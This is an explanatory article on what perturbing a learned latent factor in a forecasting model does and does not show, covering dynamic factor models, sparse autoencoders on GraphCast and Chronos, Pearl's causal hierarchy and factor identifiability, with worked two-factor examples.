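# Perturbing one learned factor in a forecasting model: what the forecast shift shows and what it cannot

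## Learned factors, forecasts and kinds of causal question

A forecasting model takes a record of the past, such as a month of sales or the last six hours of weather, and computes what will probably come next. Many current models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. A training procedure tunes the network's settings, called weights, until its forecasts fit historical data. Nobody specifies by hand which patterns the network should learn. The network condenses the past into a set of numbers, called its internal state, and computes the forecast from that state.

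One way to find out what a forecasting network has learned is to change one number in its internal state, hold the others fixed and see how the forecast changes. Each such number is a latent factor, which the network computes but nobody measures in the world. The change is called a perturbation, and it leaves the network's weights as they are. The forecast shift is the forecast with the perturbation minus the forecast without it, at each step ahead. The test takes little computation and needs no new data. Its result is easy to over-read, because "the forecast rises by two when this factor rises by one" sounds much like a claim about what would happen if something in the world increased.

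### From past data to a forecast

A network's encoder turns data into a state, and its decoder, or output map, turns a state into a forecast. Usually, another part between them refines the state or moves it forward in time.

*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) describes GraphCast, a global weather model from Google DeepMind that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. An encoder maps the weather from a latitude-longitude grid onto a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, with 512 numbers at each point. Sixteen layers update those numbers, and a decoder maps the result back to the grid. The internal state at any one layer therefore has about 21 million entries.

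Chronos, a general-purpose forecaster for single time series, processes quite different data in a similar order. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) studied its large version, which has 710 million weights. Chronos rescales each value of a series and sorts it into one of 4,096 bins, so the series becomes a string of symbols, much like text. Twenty-four encoder layers turn the string into hidden states of 1,024 numbers each, and 24 decoder layers turn those into a forecast.

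### Where the factors come from

Economists worked with small internal states long before neural networks were good at forecasting. Andreini, Izzo and Ricco (2020), in *Deep Dynamic Factor Models*, trace the dynamic factor model to 1977. It rests on the assumption that a few unobserved common factors account for most of the joint movement of hundreds of economic series. In its linear form:

$$y_t = \Lambda f_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad f_t = B_1 f_{t-1} + \dots + B_p f_{t-p} + u_t$$

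Here $y_t$ is the vector of observed series at time $t$, $f_t$ is the vector of factors, and the matrix $\Lambda$ contains the weight of each factor in each series. The leftover $\varepsilon_t$ covers measurement error and movements specific to one series. The $B$ matrices describe how the factors depend on their own past values, and the innovation $u_t$ is the part of the factors' new values that their past does not predict. To forecast the common part of the series, one estimates the current factors, rolls them forward with the $B$ matrices while setting future innovations to zero (their average), and multiplies by $\Lambda$. Andreini and colleagues, describing earlier evidence, report that as few as two factors can capture a dominant share of the variance in the main macroeconomic and financial series.

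Andreini and colleagues replaced the linear encoder with a neural network. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, whose values serve as the factors. If both halves of the network are linear and training penalises squared errors, it is equivalent to principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for compressing many correlated series. In the version they ran on US data, several nonlinear layers compute the factors, while the factor dynamics and the output map stay linear. Its forecast errors were up to about 15 percent smaller than those of the benchmarks, a conventional dynamic factor model and a simple autoregression.

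Because all the nonlinearity in that design comes before the factors, doubling the perturbation to a factor doubles the forecast shift, and the shift does not depend on the state before the perturbation. Larger networks rarely have these properties.

Nor do larger networks offer a short list of factors. One could take a single entry of the hidden state, a neuron, and perturb that. But a neuron may respond to many unrelated things, a difficulty that MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, recall from earlier work on other networks, and so they look for combinations of neurons in GraphCast instead. Their tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a few active features out of thousands. Where an ordinary autoencoder compresses, an SAE expands, and then forces nearly all of the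 expanded list to be zero. For a hidden state $h$, the variety that both MacMillan and Ouellette and Mishra use computes, in Mishra's form,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}},\, k\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

For Chronos, $h$ has 1,024 entries. The SAE computes 8,192 scores from it, keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each of these 64 scores multiplies one stored direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and the sum of the 64 products, plus a constant, approximates $h$. Training adjusts the SAE to improve this approximation and leaves the forecaster unchanged. The GraphCast SAEs turn 512 numbers into 4,096 features, of which 32 are active at each mesh point.

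SAE features come without labels, so researchers have to work out separately what each one responds to. MacMillan and Ouellette matched GraphCast features to tropical cyclones, bands of heavy rain and the extent of sea ice. Mishra fed Chronos artificial series with known trends, seasons and jumps, and labelled a feature if its activity correlated well enough with one of those properties. Of 49,152 features across six places in the network, 17.2 percent got a label. In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) built an SAE specifically for time series. Some of its features are shared by all the variables in the data, while others are each reserved for one variable, and training discourages features from switching on and off when the raw signal changes little. Two of the shared features tracked the steepness of the signal, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72. Liu and Xie do not assume that a hidden state has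 one true decomposition, so a feature's clear label doesn't prove that another SAE would have found the same feature.

Unlike an SAE feature, an economist's factor also has an equation for its next value. The SAE feature's value at later steps depends on everything else the network computes, which makes it harder to hold the other factors fixed.

### A two-factor example

A model small enough to check by hand will serve throughout. It has two factors and one output:

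$$f_1(t+1) = 0.8\, f_1(t) + u_1(t+1)$$
$$f_2(t+1) = 0.3\, f_1(t) + 0.5\, f_2(t) + u_2(t+1)$$
$$y(t) = 2 f_1(t) + f_2(t)$$

This is a linear dynamic factor model with a single observed series and no residual term. The first factor, $f_1$, decays by a fifth at each step. The second, $f_2$, decays by half but also gains 0.3 times the previous value of $f_1$. $f_2$ does not affect $f_1$. The innovations $u_1$ and $u_2$ have mean zero and are unrelated.

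Suppose the encoder maps the past to the state $f_1 = 2$, $f_2 = 1$, so the current output is 5. With innovations at zero, the next state is $f_1 = 1.6$ and $f_2 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$, and the forecast is 4.3. The next two forecasts are 3.59 and about 2.95.

Raising $f_1$ from 2 to 3 while leaving $f_2$ at 1 changes the next forecast to 6.2, a forecast shift of 1.9. Of that, 1.6 comes through the first factor's own persistence ($2 \times 0.8$) and 0.3 through its effect on the second factor.

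### Association, intervention, counterfactual

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels. The first level, association, covers what one can infer from seeing something, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. These questions are written as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$.

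Interventional questions are about what happens if someone does something, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The notation is $P(y \mid do(x))$, where *do* means that someone sets $X$ to $x$ from outside, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. People who take aspirin mostly have headaches already, so seeing someone take a tablet and giving someone a tablet support very different expectations about whether that person will have a headache.

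A counterfactual question is about one case that has already happened. For example, if I took an aspirin and my headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) writes this as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under $X = x$, given that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and the outcome was $y'$.

The small example, treated for a moment as a little world with real innovations, gives a number for each.

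- **Seeing.** Because $f_1$ feeds $f_2$, the two tend to be high together. When an observer finds $f_1$ one unit higher, $f_2$ is on average 0.4 higher too, and the next output is 2.1 higher.
- **Doing.** When someone sets $f_1$ one unit higher at time $t$, $f_2(t)$ stays where it was, and the next output is 1.9 higher.
- **Looking back.** Say the state was $(2, 1)$, the forecast was 4.3 and the output came in at 5, so the innovations added 0.7. Had $f_1$ been 3, the output would have been 6.2 plus the same 0.7, or 6.9.

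The gap between 2.1 and 1.9 is small only because the link between the factors is weak. A long record of only $f_1$ and the output that follows would give 2.1, and more data of the same kind would not bring the estimate closer to 1.9. Finding 1.9 would require either recording $f_2$ as well and knowing how the factors connect, or changing $f_1$ directly. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives the general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. Adding assumptions about the mechanism can determine those answers, and much of causal inference is working out which assumptions are enough.

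*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for research on the internals of neural networks: evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, then refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If overwriting those activations changes refusals, the researcher has shown that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak.

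The same rule applies to forecasting models. One GraphCast feature follows the extent of Arctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast never receives ice data. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather, but they say that they have shown only a correlation and that a fuller account would need causal analysis.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The count depends on how they assign verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels, and some of those assignments are debatable.

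Unlike a headache, a trained forecaster can be rerun. Anyone with access to it can use the same input and random seed and change only the factor. The result is a model-internal counterfactual, meaning what this model would have forecast had its internal state been different. Joshi and colleagues accept such a statement for a single run but are warier of broader claims. For example, to say that a component was necessary for the output, one must first specify what stays fixed when the component is removed.

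### Two meanings of "causal"

The levels do not settle which system a claim is about, and here the literature on forecasting models uses one word for two things.

Mishra reports 392 ablations in Chronos. An ablation sets a feature to zero or some neutral value, then runs the rest of the network as usual. All of them made the forecasts worse on a standard measure of error for probabilistic forecasts, and Mishra concludes that the features are "causally relevant". That is a fair description of the model's computation, since changing a feature changed the forecast. The experiments used records from electricity transformers only to measure forecast error, and did not intervene on the transformers themselves.

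Liu and Xie ran a similar test on another forecaster with data from the same benchmark, zeroing single features and measuring how far the forecast moved. They describe the result more cautiously, as showing how sensitive the forecast is to a feature inside the model, and decline to interpret it as an effect in the system that produced the data. The two experiments are of the same kind, but their descriptions differ in how much a reader is likely to assume from the word "causal".

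*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines the other meaning without reference to the forecaster. The effect of a variable $X_i$ on an outcome $Y$ is the average of $Y$ under $do(X_i = +1)$ minus its average under $do(X_i = -1)$, with $X_i$ measured in standard deviations from its mean. The *do* here applies to the process that generates the data. The paper contrasts this effect with the usual question in explainable AI, which is why the model made a given prediction. The two can differ. A variable that the outcome causes may be an excellent predictor even though changing it would not change the outcome. A variable that affects the outcome only through a second variable may be nearly useless to a model that already sees the second, even though changing it could change the outcome a great deal.

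Researchers use the same do-notation for interventions on models and on the world. Joshi and colleagues write $do(h := \tilde h)$ for overwriting a network's hidden state, while Flaxman and colleagues write $do(X_i)$ for changing a quantity in the world. Both uses are correct, so a claim that factor A "causally affects" the forecast is incomplete until it names the system intervened on. For a perturbed latent factor, that system is the model. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) calls the effect of intervening on a model the "model intervention effect" and gives the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales, which will show a non-zero effect of ice cream even though ice cream does not cause drownings.

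### Changing the input series instead

Perturbing a factor differs from a counterfactual explanation, a technique with a confusing name that changes the input series and lets the internal state change as a result. Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, were the first to formulate it for forecasting. In their example, a model forecasts 12 days of sales from the previous 14. The user sets a band in which the forecast should fall, and their algorithm, ForecastCF, adjusts the 14 past values step by step until it does. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, look for the smallest such change, counting both its size and the number of time steps it affects. They train a separate network to propose the change in about 0.007 seconds, whereas ForecastCF took between half a minute and nearly two minutes per series on one of their datasets.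 They do not explicitly require the altered series to be plausible.

Both methods keep the weights fixed, as does perturbing a factor. But a change to the input passes through the encoder and will normally move many factors at once, so it cannot isolate any of them. The methods also search in the opposite direction. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterfactual as an IF-THEN statement. Counterfactual explanations search for the IF that gives a desired THEN, whereas causal inference fixes the IF and estimates the THEN. A factor perturbation looks like causal inference in this respect, since someone chooses the change and reads off the consequence, but that consequence is still a forecast. Wang and colleagues suggest that a business might bring about the altered sales figures through marketing or pricing, which applies a result about the model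 to actual sales. Shmueli and colleagues object to that kind of step because the model's response rests on correlations in its training data, so the suggested changes may have no effect.

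## Checking that there is one definite factor to perturb

A forecast shift can be attributed to a factor only if there is one definite factor, and often there is not. Different sets of factors can produce exactly the same forecasts, yet perturbing the second factor can raise the forecast in one set and lower it in another.

### Same forecasts, opposite shifts

Take the two-factor example and define two new factors from the old ones:

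$$g_1 = \frac{2f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt5}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{-f_1 + 2f_2}{\sqrt5}$$

This rotates the axes used to read the state. It loses no information, because the old factors can be computed from the new ones as $f_1 = (2g_1 - g_2)/\sqrt5$ and $f_2 = (g_1 + 2g_2)/\sqrt5$.

The output was $2f_1 + f_2$, which is now simply $\sqrt5\, g_1$. For the next value of $g_1$, the old equations give $2f_1(t+1) + f_2(t+1) = 1.9 f_1(t) + 0.5 f_2(t)$ plus innovations. Replacing $f_1$ and $f_2$ by their expressions in $g_1$ and $g_2$, and dividing by $\sqrt5$, turns the right-hand side into $0.86\, g_1(t) - 0.18\, g_2(t)$. The same steps for $g_2$ complete the second version of the model:

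$$g_1(t+1) = 0.86\, g_1(t) - 0.18\, g_2(t) + v_1(t+1)$$
$$g_2(t+1) = 0.12\, g_1(t) + 0.44\, g_2(t) + v_2(t+1)$$
$$y(t) = \sqrt5\, g_1(t)$$

The new innovations $v_1$ and $v_2$ mix $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the same proportions as the factors.

The starting state $f_1 = 2$, $f_2 = 1$ becomes $g_1 = 2.236$, $g_2 = 0$. One step later $g_1$ is $0.86 \times 2.236 = 1.923$, and the forecast is $2.236 \times 1.923 = 4.3$, as before. The next two forecasts are again 3.59 and about 2.95. No past or future data could distinguish the two versions, because they assign the same probability to every possible series.

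Now push the second factor up by one and leave the first alone.

- **In the first version,** $f_2$ goes from 1 to 2. The next state is $f_1 = 1.6$, $f_2 = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6$, and the forecast is 4.8. The shift is +0.5.
- **In the second version,** $g_2$ goes from 0 to 1. The next $g_1$ is $1.923 - 0.18 = 1.743$, and the forecast is 3.90. The shift is −0.40.

The shifts still have opposite signs at later forecast steps. When the other factor can respond after the perturbation, the first version's forecast shifts by 0.25 at step two and 0.125 at step three, while the second's shifts by −0.52 at both steps.

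The disagreement comes from the words "leave the first alone". Raising $g_2$ by one while holding $g_1$ fixed means lowering $f_1$ by 0.447 and raising $f_2$ by 0.894. The change in $f_1$ lowers the next forecast by 0.85, and the change in $f_2$ raises it by 0.45.

Both numbers are correct. If a trained network stores its state as $g_1$ and $g_2$, the effect of its second factor is −0.40. Another network with the same forecasts may store its state differently, so its second factor may have a different effect.

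### Why the data cannot choose

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different parameter settings never give the same distribution of observations. Their simplest example of a model that is not identifiable is a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so no number of tosses can distinguish $\mu = 1, \sigma = 1$ from $\mu = 2, \sigma = 2$.

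The factors in a linear factor model can be mixed without changing its output. Write the model as $f_{t+1} = A f_t + u_{t+1}$ and $y_t = C f_t$, and let $R$ be any invertible matrix. Then the factors $Rf_t$, with dynamics $RAR^{-1}$ and output map $CR^{-1}$, give the same output, since $CR^{-1}Rf_t = Cf_t$. If the innovations are Gaussian, the mixed innovations are Gaussian too, so the mixing can't be detected from the shape of their distribution. Requiring uncorrelated innovations of equal variance narrows the choice to rotations, but $f$ and $g$ above both meet that requirement when $u_1$ and $u_2$ do. Hyvärinen and colleagues also point out that $n$ Gaussian variables have only about $n^2/2$ different covariances, too few to determine the $n^2$ entries of a mixing matrix.

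For perturbation the consequence is severe. A unit push on factor $i$ changes the forecast $h$ steps ahead by

$$C A^h R^{-1} e_i$$

where $e_i$ has a one in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The product $R^{-1}e_i$ is the $i$-th column of $R^{-1}$, and a suitable $R$ makes that column any non-zero vector at all. "Factor 2" can therefore have whatever shift any push on the state could produce.

The version of the factors a researcher gets may depend on arbitrary details of the computation. *Variational Inference of Dynamic Factor Models with Arbitrary Missing Data* (2022) describes an estimation algorithm that settles on one rotation of the factors, which can differ with the starting values.

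Neural networks have the same problem, because a flexible decoder can undo any mixing of the factors and then produce the same output. Nonlinearity also adds ambiguity of its own. With a general nonlinear decoder and data that have no time structure, even non-Gaussian factors are, as Hyvärinen and colleagues put it, seriously unidentifiable.

### What narrows the choice

Non-Gaussian innovations help in the linear case. Two independent Gaussian innovations of equal variance, plotted against each other, form a cloud that looks the same from every angle. Innovations from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, form a cloud with corners along the axes, which show where the axes are. Independent component analysis uses this by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the data, because a sum of independent quantities is generally closer to Gaussian than its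 parts.

An observed auxiliary variable, such as whether a week contains a holiday, can also help identify the factors. Suppose $u_1$ and $u_2$ both have variance 1 in ordinary weeks, but the variance of $u_1$ rises to 4 in holiday weeks. In ordinary weeks $v_1$ and $v_2$ are uncorrelated, so the $g$ version passes. In holiday weeks their covariance is −1.2, so an analyst who requires unrelated innovations in every week must reject it. For nonlinear decoders, non-Gaussianity is not enough to identify the factors, but this kind of variation or the time structure of the data makes identification possible.

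Restricting the dynamics can also help identify the factors. Under diagonal dynamics, each factor depends on its own past and no other factor's. If one factor decays at 0.8 and another at 0.5, a mixture of the two no longer has diagonal dynamics, so the restriction excludes it. The restriction allows mixtures only when the rates are equal. *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models* (2025) makes the same point for independent Gaussian factors whose autocorrelations differ. Sipilä, Nordhausen and Taskinen (2025), in *Identifiable Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders for Nonlinear and Nonstationary Spatio-Temporal Blind Source Separation*, prove a nonlinear version for Gaussian factors whose persistence or variance changes enough with time or place. Chang and Kim (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with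 Structural Dynamics*, argue that diagonal dynamics alone do nothing for Gaussian factors, which is too strong as a general statement. However, *Blind Source Separation* (2016) warns that when factors have similar spectra, meaning similar rhythms and persistence, separating them is possible in theory but unreliable in practice.

These assumptions can also select different sets of factors. The running example has a third version with diagonal dynamics, where $h_1 = f_1$ and $h_2 = f_2 - f_1$. Here $h_1$ decays at 0.8, $h_2$ decays at 0.5, and the output is $3h_1 + h_2$. A unit push on $h_1$ moves the next forecast by 2.4, whereas the same push on $f_1$ moved it by 1.9. Although $h_1$ and $f_1$ are the same series, the shifts differ because the first test holds $f_2 - f_1$ fixed and the second holds $f_2$ fixed. So even when one factor is recovered perfectly, the other factors must be right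 too.

Data from known interventions can narrow the choice further, which matters for causal claims later on.

### A theorem for forecasting models

Chang and Kim combine all three restrictions in a model that they call the Identifiable Variational Dynamic Factor Model (iVDFM). Writing $c_t$ for observed context such as the calendar, and $D$ for a neural decoder, it is

$$u_t \sim p(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad f_{t+1} = A_t f_t + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = D(f_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

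with $A_t$ and $B_t$ diagonal. Their theorem needs the following, in plain words:

- Given the context, the innovations are independent of one another and non-Gaussian, and their distribution changes enough as the context changes. With the Laplace innovations that Chang and Kim use, $r$ factors need at least $r + 1$ suitably different contexts.
- The dynamics are diagonal, and they change over time only through the context. The context must come from outside the forecast series; a feature computed from those series would break the argument.
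- The decoder never maps two different states to the same output.
- The observation noise has a fixed size, and there are no more factors than observed series.

If two versions of such a model give the same distribution of data, their factors can differ only in order, sign, scale and a constant shift. The part of this result about innovations comes from earlier work by Khemakhem and colleagues on data without dynamics. Chang and Kim extend it from innovations to factors. With diagonal dynamics, each factor is built from the history of one innovation, so this step cannot mix the factors.

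The factor's scale and sign are still arbitrary, but this is harmless if the analyst accounts for it. A one-unit push has no definite size, so the analyst should state the push in standard deviations of the factor and use an observed series to fix the sign.

No version of the running example satisfies the theorem's conditions. The $f$ version has independent innovations, but its first factor affects its second. The $h$ version has diagonal dynamics, but its innovations are correlated.

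### How well the factors come back

A theorem about unlimited data doesn't establish how well a model can recover the factors from 200 observations. Chang and Kim generated ten artificial datasets, each with five known factors, 20 observed series and 200 time steps. They paired each model's recovered factors with the true ones to maximise the average absolute correlation, and used that average as the model's score, with 1 being perfect.

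| Model | Factors with dynamics | Factors without dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| iVDFM | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Identifiable autoencoder (uses context, no dynamics) | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Variational autoencoder (no identifiability guarantee) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Deep dynamic factor model | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Linear dynamic factor model | 0.47 | 0.34 |

iVDFM leads where its dynamics have something to work on. But its lead over the plain variational autoencoder, which has no guarantee at all, is smaller than the standard deviation across runs (about 0.06). With 1,000 time steps its score rises only to 0.70.

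Another of Chang and Kim's comparisons fits the theory less well. They replaced the Laplace innovations with Gaussian ones, once in the data and once in the model. This should lower the score if identifiability drives it, but the three settings scored 0.67, 0.69 and 0.68. They reply that such scores do not measure how many versions of the factors remain possible. That is fair, but it means the scores are also no evidence that the theorem's conditions reduced that number.

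### The intervention test

Next, Chang and Kim tested whether pushes on the recovered innovations have the right effects. They built three artificial worlds, each with three factors and Laplace shocks. In the base world, all factors decay at the same rate and none affects another. In the regime world, the decay changes with the regime. In the chain world, each factor feeds the next, as in the running example. They trained iVDFM only on passive records of these worlds, 200 steps long.

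They then fixed one learned innovation at a chosen value, used the model to carry the effect forward, decoded the result and subtracted the forecast made without this push. They compared the difference with the true impulse response, which is the path of changes that the same push causes in the artificial world. Each figure below is a mean over five simulations, with its standard deviation.

| World | Correct signs | Correlation with true response | Mean squared error |
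|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.58 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.75 | 0.89 ± 1.01 |
| Regime | 0.60 ± 0.27 | 0.13 ± 0.62 | 1.28 ± 0.92 |
| Chain | 0.58 ± 0.33 | 0.20 ± 0.62 | 2.18 ± 2.40 |

Guessing signs at random would score about 0.5. A correlation of 0.21 with a spread of 0.75 means that the correlation was strongly positive in some simulations and strongly negative in others. Part of that spread may arise because the theorem leaves the factor's sign undetermined, and a factor recovered with the wrong sign gives a response with the wrong sign. A user with one trained model and no known truth would not know which kind of run they had.

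More data barely helped. In the base world, 1,000 steps gave a sign score of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.24. At 100 steps the sign score was 0.02, so far below chance that it is probably an artefact of where in the series the push fell. In the regime world, longer series cut the squared error to about a third, but the correlation stayed below 0.3. Fitting two or four factors instead of the true three made the average correlation in the base world negative.

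When Chang and Kim raised the strength of the links between factors in the chain world from 0 to 0.3, the squared error rose from 0.89 to 4.02, and at 0.5 it reached 15.26. Some of this increase probably reflects larger true responses. Still, the link in the running example has a strength of 0.3, which seems mild.

In an appendix, Chang and Kim try the harder task of estimating the whole distribution of what would have happened. They gave the model and the true base world the same history up to step 100, then fixed one shock at 3 and drew 100 possible futures of 20 steps from each. For each true shock, they used the learned innovation whose response correlated best with the truth, a choice possible only in a simulation. Even so, the best correlations were 0.66, 0.52 and 0.01.

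They measured the distance between the two sets of futures with an energy score, where lower is closer. The model's futures scored 4.80, 4.35 and 5.01 for the three shocks, while the true futures *without* the push scored 3.82, 3.44 and 3.37. So for every shock, the true futures without the push were closer to the true futures with it than the model's were. This is a demanding comparison, because the model's ordinary forecasting errors also count against it. The model's average effects pointed weakly in the right direction for two shocks (cosines of 0.32 and 0.21, where 1 is the same direction) and showed almost no alignment with the true effect for the third (−0.04).

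Chang and Kim's results support the conclusion that there is no definite response to estimate without identifiability, and that the estimate can be poor even with it. They don't support the broader conclusion Chang and Kim draw, that iVDFM matches intervention behaviour on these worlds.

### Retrain, match and compare the shifts

Few forecasting models come with a theorem guaranteeing one definite factor, and even then the theorem's assumptions are hard to check. A direct test is to retrain the model from several random seeds, which set its starting weights, and see whether the same factor appears and perturbing it shifts the forecast in the same way.

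The factors will be in a different order after retraining, so they need to be matched between the two forecasters. The Hungarian algorithm is usually used to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Similarity here should mean the correlation between factor values on the same inputs, because the two models' internal spaces share no axes. After fixing signs and scales, one can then push both factors in each pair by the same number of standard deviations, starting from the same inputs, and compare the forecast shifts at every step ahead.

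The example shows why the last comparison matters. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ have equal variance, $f_1$ and $g_1$ correlate at 0.95 and $f_2$ and $g_2$ at 0.82. The shifts for the second pair have opposite signs, even though most people would call these correlations a successful match. Regressing each factor from one run on all the factors from the other is also useful, because it can reveal mixing. A near-perfect fit combined with imperfect one-to-one correlations indicates that the factors from the two runs span the same space but lie along different axes.

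SAEs need the same check, which researchers can do by retraining only the SAE and keeping the main network fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with language models. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared 30 percent of their features. On a much smaller model, two SAEs shared 42 percent, and across nine seeds about 35 percent of features still appeared in only one SAE. TopK SAEs, the kind trained on GraphCast and Chronos, depended more on the seed than an older kind that penalises total activity.

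An SAE's settings strongly affect how many of its features recur across seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64 percent of features recurred in all three of their seeds when 64 features could be active at once, and 3 percent when 256 could, although most features in the second case hardly ever fired. The amount of training data also affects reproducibility. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million activations. As the training data grew from 5 to 50 million activations, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2 to 29 percent, while reconstruction quality was close to the reference almost from the start. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the features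 are reproducible.

Much of this instability looks like the rotation problem again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About half the features returned in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about a tenth returned in at most 5 percent. Together, those unstable features spanned much the same region of the internal space each time. To test whether mixing alone could produce this pattern, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the plane itself, but the 20 features in it returned only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 returned almost every time.

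In their experiments, removing unstable features damaged the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four unstable features were removed for every stable one. A feature with a large effect is therefore more likely to be reproducible, at least in that model.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, comes closest to the comparison of shifts recommended above. Working with two image models, Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the output:

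$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A match with no effect would score 1. In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of pairs passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. High similarity was necessary but not sufficient, since 208 of 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed in the worst setting. Over the three steps worked out earlier, $f_2$ and $g_2$ score about 5.6, although their directions have a cosine of 0.89.

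None of these studies used a forecasting model, so their percentages should not be carried over to one, but the formula can be used with forecast shifts in place of image outputs. When several training runs are not feasible, Lim and colleagues offer a partial substitute. Six statistics from one run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 percent of the time. The best single statistic was how closely a feature's direction was crowded by its neighbours. Crowded features were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. A good score makes a feature more likely to reappear in another run, but it does not test the feature's forecast shift.

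### Names are hypotheses

Learned factors have no names, so economists usually name them after the known series they move with. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) uses the weights of three factors in each series to label them real activity, prices and financial conditions. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) lists the series most correlated with each factor and gives only absolute correlations, because the sign is arbitrary.

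A factor's name often fits it only loosely. *Bayesian Estimation of the Eigenstructure in High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models* (2026) identifies one factor as interest rates with some confidence and the other, more tentatively, as broad domestic conditions. The name can also depend on how the factors are rotated. *A Korean Macroeconomic Database for Data-Rich Policy Analysis and U.S.--Korea Dependence* (2025) rotates its factors by a fixed 45 degrees before naming them, with names that include interest rates, industrial activity and housing permits. A different angle would have changed the correlations and perhaps the names.

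The task gets harder with neural encoders. *Time-varying Factor Augmented Vector Autoregression with Grouped Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) concerns models that forecast a few key indicators together with latent factors. It notes that standard attribution methods, applied to an ordinary autoencoder, tend to show every factor noticeably influencing most of the series, which makes the factors hard to name. To address this, it uses an autoencoder with a grouped, sparse structure, and it treats identifiable factors as a precondition for impulse responses.

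Naming a factor after a variable it correlates with claims only an association. Suppose an observed price index follows $f_2$ exactly. A researcher with the first version of the running example would call $f_2$ the price factor. A researcher with the second would find a correlation of 0.82 between the index and $g_2$, and could reasonably call $g_2$ the price factor. One would report that raising the price factor raises the forecast, and the other would report that it lowers the forecast. A factor's sign can also mislead. When Chang and Kim fitted iVDFM to influenza records, the factor they read as epidemic burden had a correlation of about −0.7 with doctor visits, so raising it corresponds to less illness.

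A convincing label does not show that a feature is reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found features that had highly rated descriptions but no counterpart in a second SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score well, although few of the features reappeared with a different seed.

Interventions can also test a factor's name, but a wrong name may pass. Causal abstraction, set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), looks for a translation between a network's internal state and the variables of a simple algorithm, such that changing either has matching consequences. This translation is itself learned. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if it may be any nonlinear map, then under mild conditions every algorithm can be matched perfectly to every network. One condition is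 that different inputs never lead to the same internal state. A layer then still contains everything about the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and it held on new test inputs, so it was not simple memorisation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a related problem in small trained networks, where several incompatible explanations passed the same strict causal tests.

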